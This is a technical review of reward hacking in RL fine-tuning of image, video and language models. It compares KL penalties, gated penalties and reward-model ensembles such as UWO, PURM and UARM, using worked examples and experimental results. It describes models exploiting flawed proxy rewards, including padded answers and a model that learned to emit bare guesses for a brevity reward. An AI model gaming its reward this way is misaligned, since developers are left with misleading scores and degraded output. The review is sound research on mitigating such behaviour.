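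Suppose the reference model answers a prompt with photographs half the time and paintings half the time, and training cuts the photographs to 1%. The reverse KL divergence is 0.64 and the forward KL divergence is 1.61. If photographs fall to 0.01%, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, while forward KL rises to 3.9. Forward KL is much more sensitive to the loss of outputs the model used to produce.

Ye and colleagues are more concerned with reliability. Calculating the reverse divergence means showing the policy's half-finished pictures to the reference model and comparing the two models' predictions for the next step. As training pushes the policy toward higher reward, those pictures become unlike anything in the reference model's training data. The reference model's predictions are then a poor guide to what a normal picture looks like, and small differences at each step can add up to a large change.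 In one run with a heavy penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos later. This doesn't refute the theory behind the penalty, because a stable divergence can still be large, but it shows that a flat KL curve doesn't prove that a run is safe.

The DDRL method takes a real image or video, adds noise and trains the model to predict that noise, exactly as in the model's original training. This loss is equivalent to the forward divergence from the data. DDRL adds it to the usual RL update, so the model keeps training on real data while it is optimized for reward. DDRL doesn't need to keep a reference model in memory.

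Simply swapping reverse KL for forward KL would change the optimal policy. Ye and colleagues show that passing the reward through the function $-e^{-x}$ restores the familiar optimum, with the data distribution in place of the reference model:

$$p^*(x) \propto e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}\, p_{\text{data}}(x).$$

However, the algorithm they actually run omits that function to keep reward scales comparable with other methods, so the theorem motivates the algorithm but does not strictly apply to it.

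The experiments used about a million GPU-hours, mostly on NVIDIA's Cosmos2.5 video models with 2 and 14 billion parameters. Fifteen people made about 9,600 blind comparisons of videos. DDRL beat the original model, Flow-GRPO (Liu and colleagues' method, with uniform KL) and DanceGRPO (which has no KL penalty) in all eight combinations of model size, reward and task. In these 24 matchups, DDRL's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 3 to 23 percentage points. Each matchup received about 400 votes on average, so the smallest margins could be chance, but all 24 favoured DDRL. Half the voters were co-authors of the paper. Blind voting reduces that problem, but an author may still recognise the look of each method.

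With the smaller model and the VideoAlign reward, uniform KL left the text-to-video score at its starting value of 0.41. DDRL raised it to 0.60 and DanceGRPO to 0.72, but voters preferred DDRL's videos to DanceGRPO's by 10.5 points.

DDRL also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without any real images. Ye and colleagues used images generated by the original model as the data, often with misspelt text. DDRL reached an OCR accuracy of 0.82, against 0.85 for Flow-GRPO, and voters preferred DDRL by 22 points. The data can evidently protect backgrounds and realism even when they contain errors in the skill being trained. But if neither the data nor the original model contains a style that people would like, DDRL holds the policy away from that style much as uniform KL does.

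### Comparing methods at equal reward

A method can look resistant to reward hacking simply because it has learned less. The original model, for example, has no drift and keeps its full diversity, but it can't spell the text in its images correctly. Training for the same number of steps does not solve this, because a slower method will have optimized the reward less by the end, leaving less opportunity for hacking. GARDO's comparison with uniform KL has this weakness, since the two runs reached different OCR scores.

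In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead compare models when each first reaches the same reward. The targets are 0.95 and 0.96 on GenEval and 0.96 on OCR, and a method counts as reaching a target only if all three of its training runs do.

The trained model and the original each generate 64 images per prompt. Drift is the Fréchet distance between the two sets, which compares the average and spread of image features extracted by a neural network. When that network is Inception, a common choice, the distance is called FID. Diversity is the average DreamSim distance between pairs of images from the trained model. DreamSim is designed to match human judgements of similarity. Scorers such as ImageReward and PickScore can't replace these measures, because they score one image at a time and can't detect when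 a model keeps making the same picture.

Passaro and colleagues start from RAM, a fast training method with a KL-style penalty. On GenEval, raising the penalty's coefficient from 1 to 3 cut the drift at a score of 0.95 from 133 to 113. At 4, the model no longer reached 0.95 reliably. This is good evidence for both sides of the argument about uniform KL, since a stronger penalty reduced drift at equal reward but eventually limited the reward the model could reliably reach.

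Their method, DFR, keeps the KL penalty and adds a bonus or deduction to each image's advantage. In the version based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the gap between two distributions, the addition is proportional to

$$r_{\text{MMD}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\big[\rho(x, x')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\rho(x, y)\big],$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between images in the generator's own compressed format. An image gains by differing from the policy's other images for that prompt and loses by differing from the original model's. Another version rewards only DreamSim diversity. The table compares both with the best KL-only setting that reached each target.

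| Method | GenEval 0.96: drift (FID) | GenEval 0.96: diversity | OCR 0.96: drift (FID) | OCR 0.96: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.302 | – | 0.258 |
| KL penalty only | 120 | 0.174 | 137 | 0.192 |
| KL plus MMD | 111 | 0.196 | 125 | 0.197 |
| KL plus DreamSim | 114 | 0.225 | 136 | 0.224 |

The gains are partial, since even the most varied model lost a quarter of the original model's diversity on GenEval. The additions slowed each training step by only 3–9%, but some versions needed noticeably more steps to reach the target.

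Equal reward here means equal proxy reward, so two models that both score 0.96 on GenEval may differ in how many of their passing images would satisfy a person. Drift from the original model is not always harmful, since a model has to change to learn what people like. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that their method preserves the original model's biases along with its diversity. They did not test GARDO, so how a gated penalty would perform under this protocol is unknown.

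### Loosening the penalty on high scorers

ADRPO also restrains nearly every sample, but its coefficient is $\beta_0 - A$, where $A$ is the advantage, so it restrains the samples with the highest reward least. For image generators, Fan and colleagues set $\beta_0 = 1$ and clip the advantage to between −1 and 1, so the coefficient ranges from 0 to 2. The advantage is the reward minus the average for that prompt, and it isn't divided by the standard deviation as in GRPO. The penalty is a squared difference between the two models' predictions, which is closely related to the KL penalty for flow models.

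When used to train Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, ADRPO raised the score from 29.3 to 33.0 and left diversity about where it started, at 5.1. A method with a fixed penalty reached 31.4, and its diversity fell to 3.9. Comparing the two at equal reward probably wouldn't change which did better, since the fixed-penalty method was behind on both measures. But that method also used a different rule for learning from rewards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty.

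The batch of ten shop signs from the previous section shows how ADRPO and the gate differ. The average OCR score was 0.735. Image A had perfect lettering on a ruined shopfront and scored 1.00, so its advantage under ADRPO is 0.265 and its coefficient is 0.735. The table gives each penalty as a multiple of the method's baseline coefficient.

| Image | OCR score | Uniform KL | ADRPO | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
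| A: perfect text, ruined picture | 1.00 | 1 | 0.74 | 1 |
| B: one wrong letter, good picture | 0.95 | 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
| I: half the letters wrong, good picture | 0.50 | 1 | 1.24 | 0 |

ADRPO restrains image A the least in the batch, while the gate restrains only A. With GRPO's normalised advantage of 1.29 and the same clipping, ADRPO's penalty on A would be zero.

### What each side expects to go wrong

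Defenders of broad restraint would expect a gated model to develop problems that its scorers don't detect. It might acquire a new defect, or settle on one attractive picture per prompt, as Liu and colleagues' unpenalised PickScore model did. If drift gave all 24 images for a prompt the same new flaw, their relative rankings would reveal little about it, and the gate would still leave about nine-tenths of them unpenalised.

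Defenders of the gate would expect a penalty on every sample to fail when the reference model mostly lacks the skill being trained. Training would stall below the target, as RAM did on GenEval at its highest setting, and developers would respond by lowering $\beta$ for every image. That would weaken the penalty on the ruined shopfronts as well as on the good pictures.

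## The case for lowering the reward where reward models disagree

Uniform and gated KL penalties both leave the proxy reward unchanged. If an image gets an undeserved score of 0.9, GRPO still uses that score to compute advantages, and the penalty has to counteract the resulting incentive to produce similar images. The alternative is to lower the score. When reward models disagree about a sample, training uses a smaller reward than the highest score any of them gave, so the policy gains less from producing such samples.

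Reward hacking starts with an overestimated reward, and lowering the reward where reward models disagree directly removes part of the overestimate. By the ratio formula, cutting an image's reward by 0.1 at $\beta = 0.04$ makes it about 12 times rarer relative to other images, however unusual the image is for the reference model. Offline RL methods such as that of Bai and colleagues already lower value estimates where those estimates disagree. Most work that does the same with reward models is on language models and RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers.

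### Five copies of one reward model

Later work builds on the experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). To tell whether a rise in proxy reward reflected real improvement, Coste and colleagues followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton in replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the true reward. They trained much smaller proxy models, most with 44 million parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers, then trained the policy using only the proxies' rewards. Because real annotators often disagree, they also made a version of the data in which they flipped 25% of the choices.

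They trained five proxies on identical data with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples, so all disagreement among the five comes from those two sources. They then combined the five scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ in three ways:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

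Averaging the reward models' scores offers limited protection, because one model with a large error can still raise the mean. Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score, which is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the answer. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between the models' scores from their mean.

Coste and colleagues first applied these rules to best-of-$n$ sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest reward is selected. With $n$ as high as 12,500, an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward has many chances to appear. All three rules beat the average single model's gold score, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, increasing $n$ eventually lowered the gold score under the mean, but this never happened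 under WCO or UWO with either kind of label.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because gold scores have no natural zero. Win rates are clearer. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, the final answers got higher gold scores than those obtained with a single reward model.

| Size of each proxy | Method | Mean of five | UWO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
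| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-$n$ sampling, most of the benefit came from having five models, and the variance penalty added little. The penalty mattered more under PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the RL algorithm from which GRPO descends, because the policy changes over thousands of steps and can move steadily towards whatever the mean overrates. Coste and colleagues found that with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, so the policy was drifting towards answers on which the models disagreed. Under UWO the variance grew by only about 20%.

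PPO still needed a KL penalty under the cautious rules. Without one, the gold score declined somewhat under both WCO and UWO. A small penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ stopped the decline without noticeably hurting performance, which held up when training was extended from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. With a single reward model, stopping the decline took a penalty 20 times larger, $\beta = 0.2$, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

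Picking the best of the five models would not have achieved the same. The model with the worst validation loss was not exploited in best-of-$n$ sampling, while others with better losses were. Adding a fifth model brought little improvement in most cases.

Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during training and left open whether ensembles would help when developers keep collecting new judgements. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each of four rounds, they gathered preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and then trained the policy again. They tried rewarding the policy with the mean and the minimum of the scores from all reward models so far. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth under every design. Pooling the preference data from all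 rounds made the largest difference, as one would expect if most of the uncertainty came from missing data.

### Training copies that differ

Copies that share their data and most of their starting weights may be too similar to disagree when they should. The risk is greater with LoRA, because the copies then differ only in their small add-ons. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that disagreement in an ordinary LoRA ensemble rose quickly early in training and then could not separate good answers from those of an over-optimised policy.

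Their method, UP-RLHF, makes the five add-ons differ. Each add-on includes a small matrix, and stacking five identical matrices gives no more independent rows than one. Zhai and colleagues therefore push training towards stacks with many independent rows. Their measure is the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which is easy to optimise. With this training, disagreement rose gradually as the policy drifted. On one of two tasks, diversity also raised the reward model's accuracy from 71% to 72%. The add-ons amount to 1–5% of the base model's parameters, so five of them take far less memory than five full models.

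The reward that the policy trains on is

$$r(x) - \beta_2\big(u(x) - \bar u\big),$$

where $r$ is the mean score, $u$ is the standard deviation across the five and $\bar u$ is the average of $u$ over earlier samples. An answer on which the models agree more than usual earns a small bonus.

UP-RLHF keeps an ordinary KL penalty alongside the disagreement penalty. Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone is weak where it is most needed. For a single answer, the KL penalty is proportional to $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$. If the policy produces a bad answer less often than the reference model did, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. If the reward model also overrates that answer, the KL term gives no protection. The disagreement penalty does not depend on this ratio.

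In summarising Reddit posts, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean reward still over-optimised, and adding the disagreement penalty eliminated the problem. Both runs used the same reward models, so the comparison isolates the penalty's effect well. With the penalty, the policy's proxy score was lower but its gold score was higher. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too conservative about good answers that are only slightly unusual. They suggest balancing the KL and uncertainty terms for each sample, which is close to what GARDO later did.

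*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to methods that learn a policy from preference data without training a separate reward model. It derives several reward estimates from the data, takes the lowest and keeps a KL term.

### One formula for all three rules

Coste and colleagues presented the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty as separate options, with $\lambda$ to be tuned. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They replace a sample's single reward with a distribution $p$ of possible rewards. Five reward models, for example, supply five equally likely values. An imaginary adversary may swap $p$ for a less favourable distribution $Q$, but must pay for the change in KL divergence. The effective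 reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p) \Big\}.$$

This is the same kind of problem as finding the optimal policy under a KL penalty, except that the adversary wants low rewards. The solution therefore has the same form with the sign reversed: $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$. Substituting it back gives

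$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

When $\beta$ is very large, any change to $p$ costs too much, so $Q$ stays equal to $p$ and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free. The adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. For values in between, expanding the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots,$$

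where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. If the scores follow a bell curve, every term after the second is zero. What remains is the variance penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

The optimal policy multiplies each sample's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$. With this formula, $e^{\tilde r/\beta}$ equals $1/\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$, the harmonic mean of the factors that the individual reward models would give. Averaging the rewards instead gives the geometric mean. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest members, so one low score is enough to keep a sample's factor small.

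Mathematics alone does not settle whether disagreement should lower the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian argument without an adversary leads to $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward of uncertain samples. The argument for lowering it anyway is that a policy trained to find high scores will also find overestimates, which biases the reward models' errors upward on its samples. It is therefore reasonable to model the policy's search as an adversary.

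Setting $\lambda$ to $1/(2\beta)$ would spare developers from tuning it. However, the adversary's $\beta$ need not match the policy's, and Hahami and colleagues equate them only for simplicity. Coste and colleagues' successful PPO runs used $\lambda = 0.5$ with a KL coefficient of 0.01, where the formula gives $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for poorly calibrated variances. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%, and multiplying it by 50 would produce large errors in the reward. They ran no training experiments, so the formula's value for $\lambda$ remains untested.

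### Three scores under each rule

Suppose three reward models give an image 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6, the minimum is 0.4 and the variance is about 0.047. All three models give 0.5 to each of the other three images in its GRPO group. The table shows the image's reward under each rule and its advantage with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Rule | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the division |
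|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 0.900 | 1.73 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.600 | 1.73 | 0.08 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.577 | 1.73 | 0.06 |
| Full formula, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.441 | −1.73 | −0.04 |
| Minimum | 0.400 | −1.73 | −0.08 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 12.5$ | 0.017 | −1.73 | −0.36 |
| Gate | 0.900, plus a KL cost | 1.73 | 0.30 |

The value 12.5 is $1/(2\beta)$ for $\beta = 0.04$. It produces a reward of 0.017, far below the lowest of the three scores, and no weighted average of them could be that low. With these scores, the variance penalty pushes the reward below the lowest score whenever $\beta$ is less than about 0.12. Hahami and colleagues warn of the same problem in an ensemble of ten models, eight of which score a suspect answer highly. The full formula avoids this problem because its result is never below the lowest score.

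GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can completely cancel a cut in reward. In this group, lowering the image's score from 0.9 to 0.577 leaves its advantage at 1.73, because it still scores highest and the other three scores are identical. This is an extreme case, and in a more varied group the cut would reduce the advantage, though usually by less than the change in reward suggests. Coste and colleagues used PPO, so their results do not show how well a mild variance penalty works with GRPO.

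With the first model as the proxy and the other two as auxiliaries, the image beats all three others on the proxy and none on either auxiliary. Its $U$ is therefore 0.75, compared with −0.125 for each of the others, and the gate flags it. Its reward stays at 0.9 and its advantage at 1.73, but its loss now includes 0.04 times the KL divergence from the reference model.

Training with the minimum therefore makes the image less likely. With the gate, the reward still pushes the policy towards the image, and the policy moves that way unless the KL cost is large enough to offset the reward. If the 0.9 is spurious, the minimum is the safer rule. If the image deserves its 0.9 and the other two scores are wrong, the minimum teaches the policy to avoid a good image, while the gate only slows the policy's move towards it.

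### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running five reward models on every sample takes a lot of compute when each is a large language model. Two recent methods instead train a single model to output an estimate of its own uncertainty.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the reward model two outputs, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Their model, PURM, learns from ordinary preference pairs. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

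$$P(1 \succ 2) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\text{sigmoid}(z)\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_1 - \mu_2,\; \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2\big),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the means already put the pair in the right order, a wider curve lowers the predicted probability of the correct choice, so training narrows it. If they are in the wrong order, a wider curve raises that probability, so training widens it. The model learns a spread without anyone labelling uncertainty.

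For the penalty, Sun and colleagues do not use $\sigma$ directly, because its importance depends on how far apart the means are. They calculate how much an answer's curve overlaps with those of other recent answers:

$$\text{BC} = \sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2 / v}\;\, e^{-d^2/(4v)}.$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two means and $v$ is the sum of the two variances. The uncertainty $u$ is the average overlap, and the reward becomes $\mu - \lambda u$ with $\lambda = 10$.

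They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained model's answers with GPT-4o's. The table gives each method's best win rate and the training step at which it occurred.

| Reward | Best win rate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five | 47.0% | 896 |
| WCO | 50.3% | 896 |
| UWO | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

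PURM did best. The five-model ensemble delayed the decline by only about 250 steps and hardly changed the peak, a much weaker effect than Coste and colleagues found. This may be because the ensemble's spread varied little between types of prompt. In another of Sun and colleagues' tests, the spread was about the same on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese as on ordinary chat, whereas PURM's uncertainty was higher on those four. The comparison favours PURM in one respect, because Sun and colleagues tried several penalty weights for PURM but took UWO's from earlier work.

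The overlap measure can be weak against reward hacking because an answer whose mean is far above everything seen so far overlaps with very little, so it counts as certain unless its $\sigma$ is also large. Moving one of two identical curves up by four standard deviations reduces their overlap from 1 to 0.14 and, with $\lambda = 10$, the penalty from 10 to 1.4. PURM therefore relies on $\sigma$ growing on unfamiliar answers. If $\sigma$ does not grow enough, the penalty is smaller for an extreme score than for ordinary ones, which increases the extreme score's lead.

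*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts GRPO's advantage instead of the reward. Its example has four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded, heavily formatted answer scores 20.0 and a good, concise one scores 8.0. The padded answer's high score raises the group average to 9.0, so GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 1.66 and the good one −0.15.

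Their method, UARM, has the reward model predict a range of quantiles for each answer's reward. A held-out set of rated answers then determines how wide the interval between quantiles must be to contain the real rating 90% of the time. This calibration step is called conformal prediction. UARM converts the width for answer $i$ into a noise variance $n_i^2$ and subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to estimate the real variation in quality, $s^2$. The new advantage is

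$$\tilde A_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward. A wide interval makes the first factor small and mutes the answer's influence. Because this factor comes after the normalisation, the division cannot cancel it.

In the example, the method shrinks the padded answer's advantage but still penalizes the good answer. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The padded answer's advantage drops from 1.66 to about 0.40. But $\bar r$ is still the plain average of 9.0, so the good answer stays below it, and its advantage falls from −0.15 to −0.22 because $s$ is smaller than the original standard deviation. The conversion from width to noise also divides the interval's full width by a factor meant for half of it. For a normal distribution, this makes the noise variance four times too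 large and the method more cautious than intended.

Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking, but their experiments test only the reward model. They measure how well the model predicts ratings for the half of the test answers with the lowest reported uncertainty. On three datasets, UARM explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for an ensemble of separately trained models. One model can evidently identify its reliable predictions better than an ensemble can, at least on data like its training set. The calibration set comes from the same source as the training set, and Pan and colleagues note that the intervals may become unreliable as RL moves the policy's answers away from the calibration set.

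### Why ready-made scorers need ranks

None of these experiments trained an image generator, and GARDO could not simply adopt their formulas. Five copies of one reward model estimate the same quantity on roughly the same scale, so if their scores differ, at least one is wrong. GARDO's three scorers measure different things on different scales.

Differences in scale between reward models are alone enough to mislead a variance penalty. When He and colleagues trained on OCR without a KL penalty, the average scores for OCR, Aesthetic and ImageReward went from 0.58, 5.07 and 0.83 to 0.93, 4.67 and 0.61. If we treat each set of averages as the scores of one typical image, the variance among the three scores falls from 4.24 to 3.40 as the policy hacks the reward, because Aesthetic's drop brings it closer to the other two. The minimum also rises from 0.58 to 0.61, so both a variance penalty and a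 rule that uses the lowest score would have favored the hacked model.

Rescaling can put the judges' scores on a common scale. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) subtracts each judge's average score and divides by a scale factor, both calculated on data not used for training. Even after rescaling, measuring disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the judges share.

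Even after rescaling, the scorers measure different things. In the earlier batch of ten shop signs, image A had perfect lettering on a ruined picture, and image I was an attractive picture with half the letters wrong. If the reward were the average of the three win rates minus 0.5 times their variance, image A would receive a reward of 0.34 and image I would receive 0.54. Image I's reward is above the batch average, so training would reinforce signs with half the letters wrong. The variance penalty doesn't change the order of the two images because the scorers disagree equally about both. This reward also makes the auxiliary scorers part of the training goal, and Hong and colleagues found that combining several rewards only partly prevents hacking.

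GARDO avoids this by keeping the auxiliaries out of the reward. Its win rates need no calibration data, but comparing them across reward models is still inexact. Afrin and Shihab point out that converting scores to ranks does not by itself justify adding them across judges, and GARDO averages two win rates and subtracts the result from a third. Beating 90% of a batch on OCR might mean one more correct letter, while the same win rate on Aesthetic might reflect a large difference in quality. An error from this mismatch puts GARDO's KL penalty on the wrong image but doesn't change any image's reward, whereas in a method that lowers rewards it would change what the policy learns to produce.

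The choice also depends on the proxy. A developer training on PickScore could retrain it five times with different seeds and use the variance in their scores much as Coste and colleagues did. This isn't possible with OCR, because the software is a fixed program with no seed to vary.

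## What the gated training runs achieved, and which part was responsible

Besides the gate, GARDO regularly replaces the reference model and weights advantages by how varied the images are. He et al. also recommend dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With the gate and these changes combined, training was nearly as fast as unpenalised training and did much less damage to image quality. The published runs don't show how much of that success came from the gate.

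### Text rendering and object composition

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on two proxy rewards, OCR for 600 steps and GenEval for 2,000. At 49 seconds per step, the runs would take about 8 and 27 hours on eight processors. To check quality, they generated four images with each model for each of the 200 prompts in DrawBench, a general test set, and scored them with five metrics not used in the training reward. They measured diversity as the average distance between images made from the same prompt, using features from the vision network DINOv3. The table shows two of the five quality metrics.

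| Training | Proxy score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 (OCR), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| **OCR, 600 steps** | | | | |
| No KL | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| Uniform KL, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Gate and resets | 0.91 | 22.41 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Full GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| **GenEval, 2,000 steps** | | | | |
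| No KL | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Uniform KL, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| Gate and resets | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On OCR, full GARDO learned almost as fast as the unpenalised run and kept quality at the original model's level. On GenEval, it matched the unpenalised score of 0.95 and avoided about 86% of the fall in HPSv3 and 88% of the fall in PickScore, but both metrics still ended below the original model's. Uniform KL raised both metrics but reached only 0.81 on GenEval after 2,000 steps. That score need not be a ceiling, since Liu and colleagues' penalised model reached 0.95 with longer training.

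He and colleagues also continued the OCR run to 1,400 steps. Text accuracy rose to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and PickScore from 22.41 to 22.31. The decline is small, but it suggests GARDO slows the loss of quality without stopping it.

Two of the five quality metrics, Aesthetic and ImageReward, are also the gate's auxiliary reward models. The gate holds back images that they rank low, so good results on them are weaker evidence than good results on PickScore or HPSv3. After training on GenEval, both auxiliary scores were higher than the original model's (5.09 against 5.07 for Aesthetic, 0.95 against 0.83 for ImageReward), while PickScore and HPSv3 were lower. The fifth metric, CLIP score, rose from 28.2 to 29.4, as one would expect from this training. The overlap doesn't fully explain the results, because uniform KL did slightly better than GARDO even on the two auxiliaries.

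### A second algorithm, a larger generator and a counting test

GARDO's best results came when He and colleagues applied it to a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, with GenEval as the reward. DiffusionNFT directly adjusts the generator's predicted direction of change at each noise-removal step, without calculating how probable each image was.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
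|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL | 400 | 0.94 | 21.85 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| Uniform KL, $\beta = 0.04$ | 400 | 0.72 | 22.54 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| Uniform KL, $\beta = 0.04$ | 1,200 | 0.90 | 21.96 | 10.04 | 13.70 |
| Full GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

Here GARDO beat uniform KL on the proxy, on both quality metrics and on diversity, even when uniform KL ran for three times as many steps. GARDO still lost a third of the original model's diversity. In the two uniform KL rows, quality falls as the proxy score rises. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly reports that penalised and unpenalised runs hack in similar ways once they reach comparable rewards, so the penalty mainly changes how long this takes. But Liu and colleagues' penalised GenEval model kept its image quality at 0.95, so the outcome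 evidently depends on the algorithm and settings.

He and colleagues also trained Flux.1-dev on HPSv2. GARDO raised the reward faster than Flow-GRPO with uniform KL, and it scored higher than both Flow-GRPO and the original model on rewards it was not trained on. In the sample images, ordinary GRPO added unnecessary or unwanted detail. This run matters because its proxy is a neural network, whereas OCR and GenEval are rule-based. However, He and colleagues tested only the complete method on Flux.1-dev and with DiffusionNFT, so neither experiment shows which part was responsible.

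The counting test measures whether training can produce a skill that the original model almost entirely lacks. The training prompts were for images of one to nine objects, and the test prompts were for ten or eleven.

| Training, 2,000 steps | Accuracy on training task | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Uniform KL, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
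| Uniform KL, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No KL | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Full GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

He et al. attribute the result to freedom from the universal penalty, along with the resets and the diversity weighting. Freedom from the universal penalty can't explain GARDO's lead over the run with no penalty. A uniform penalty of 0.01 also did about as well as no penalty on ten and eleven objects, despite much lower accuracy on the training task. Something else in GARDO probably produced the improvement on ten objects. The difference on eleven is small enough to be noise, and the results have no error ranges.

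### Training on the auxiliary scores

If Aesthetic and ImageReward can detect bad pictures, a developer could add them to the reward. He and colleagues tried such a mixture, with 80% of the weight on OCR, but it was slow to learn text rendering. They compare it with GARDO only on OCR learning curves, so it is unclear whether the summed reward protected image quality better.

The summed reward might have contributed to the result, because it corrects a ranking that the gate leaves in place. In the earlier batch of ten shop signs, image A had perfect lettering on a ruined picture, and image B was a good photograph with one wrong letter. With the OCR reward alone, A has the highest advantage, 1.29. With the summed reward, A's advantage falls to 0.37 and B has the highest, 1.29.

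A policy trained on several rewards may neglect the main task for whichever reward is easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewarding language models for correct answers to mathematics problems and adding an easier reward for either brevity or a negative final answer. When correctness and brevity were weighted equally, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to output bare guesses of about nine tokens. It solved 22% of the test problems within four attempts, compared with 63% for a model trained on correctness alone.

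Even with a weight of only 0.1 on the easy reward, accuracy still collapsed in three of the four combinations of model size and second reward. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If none of eight answers is correct and one is brief, the brief answer earns 0.1 and the others earn 0, but after the division its advantage is 2.65, the same as with a weight of 1. The weight therefore has no effect on problems so hard that every answer is wrong. Li and colleagues fixed this by giving the brevity reward only to correct answers, which kept the solve rate at 58% and made responses 44% shorter than training on correctness alone.

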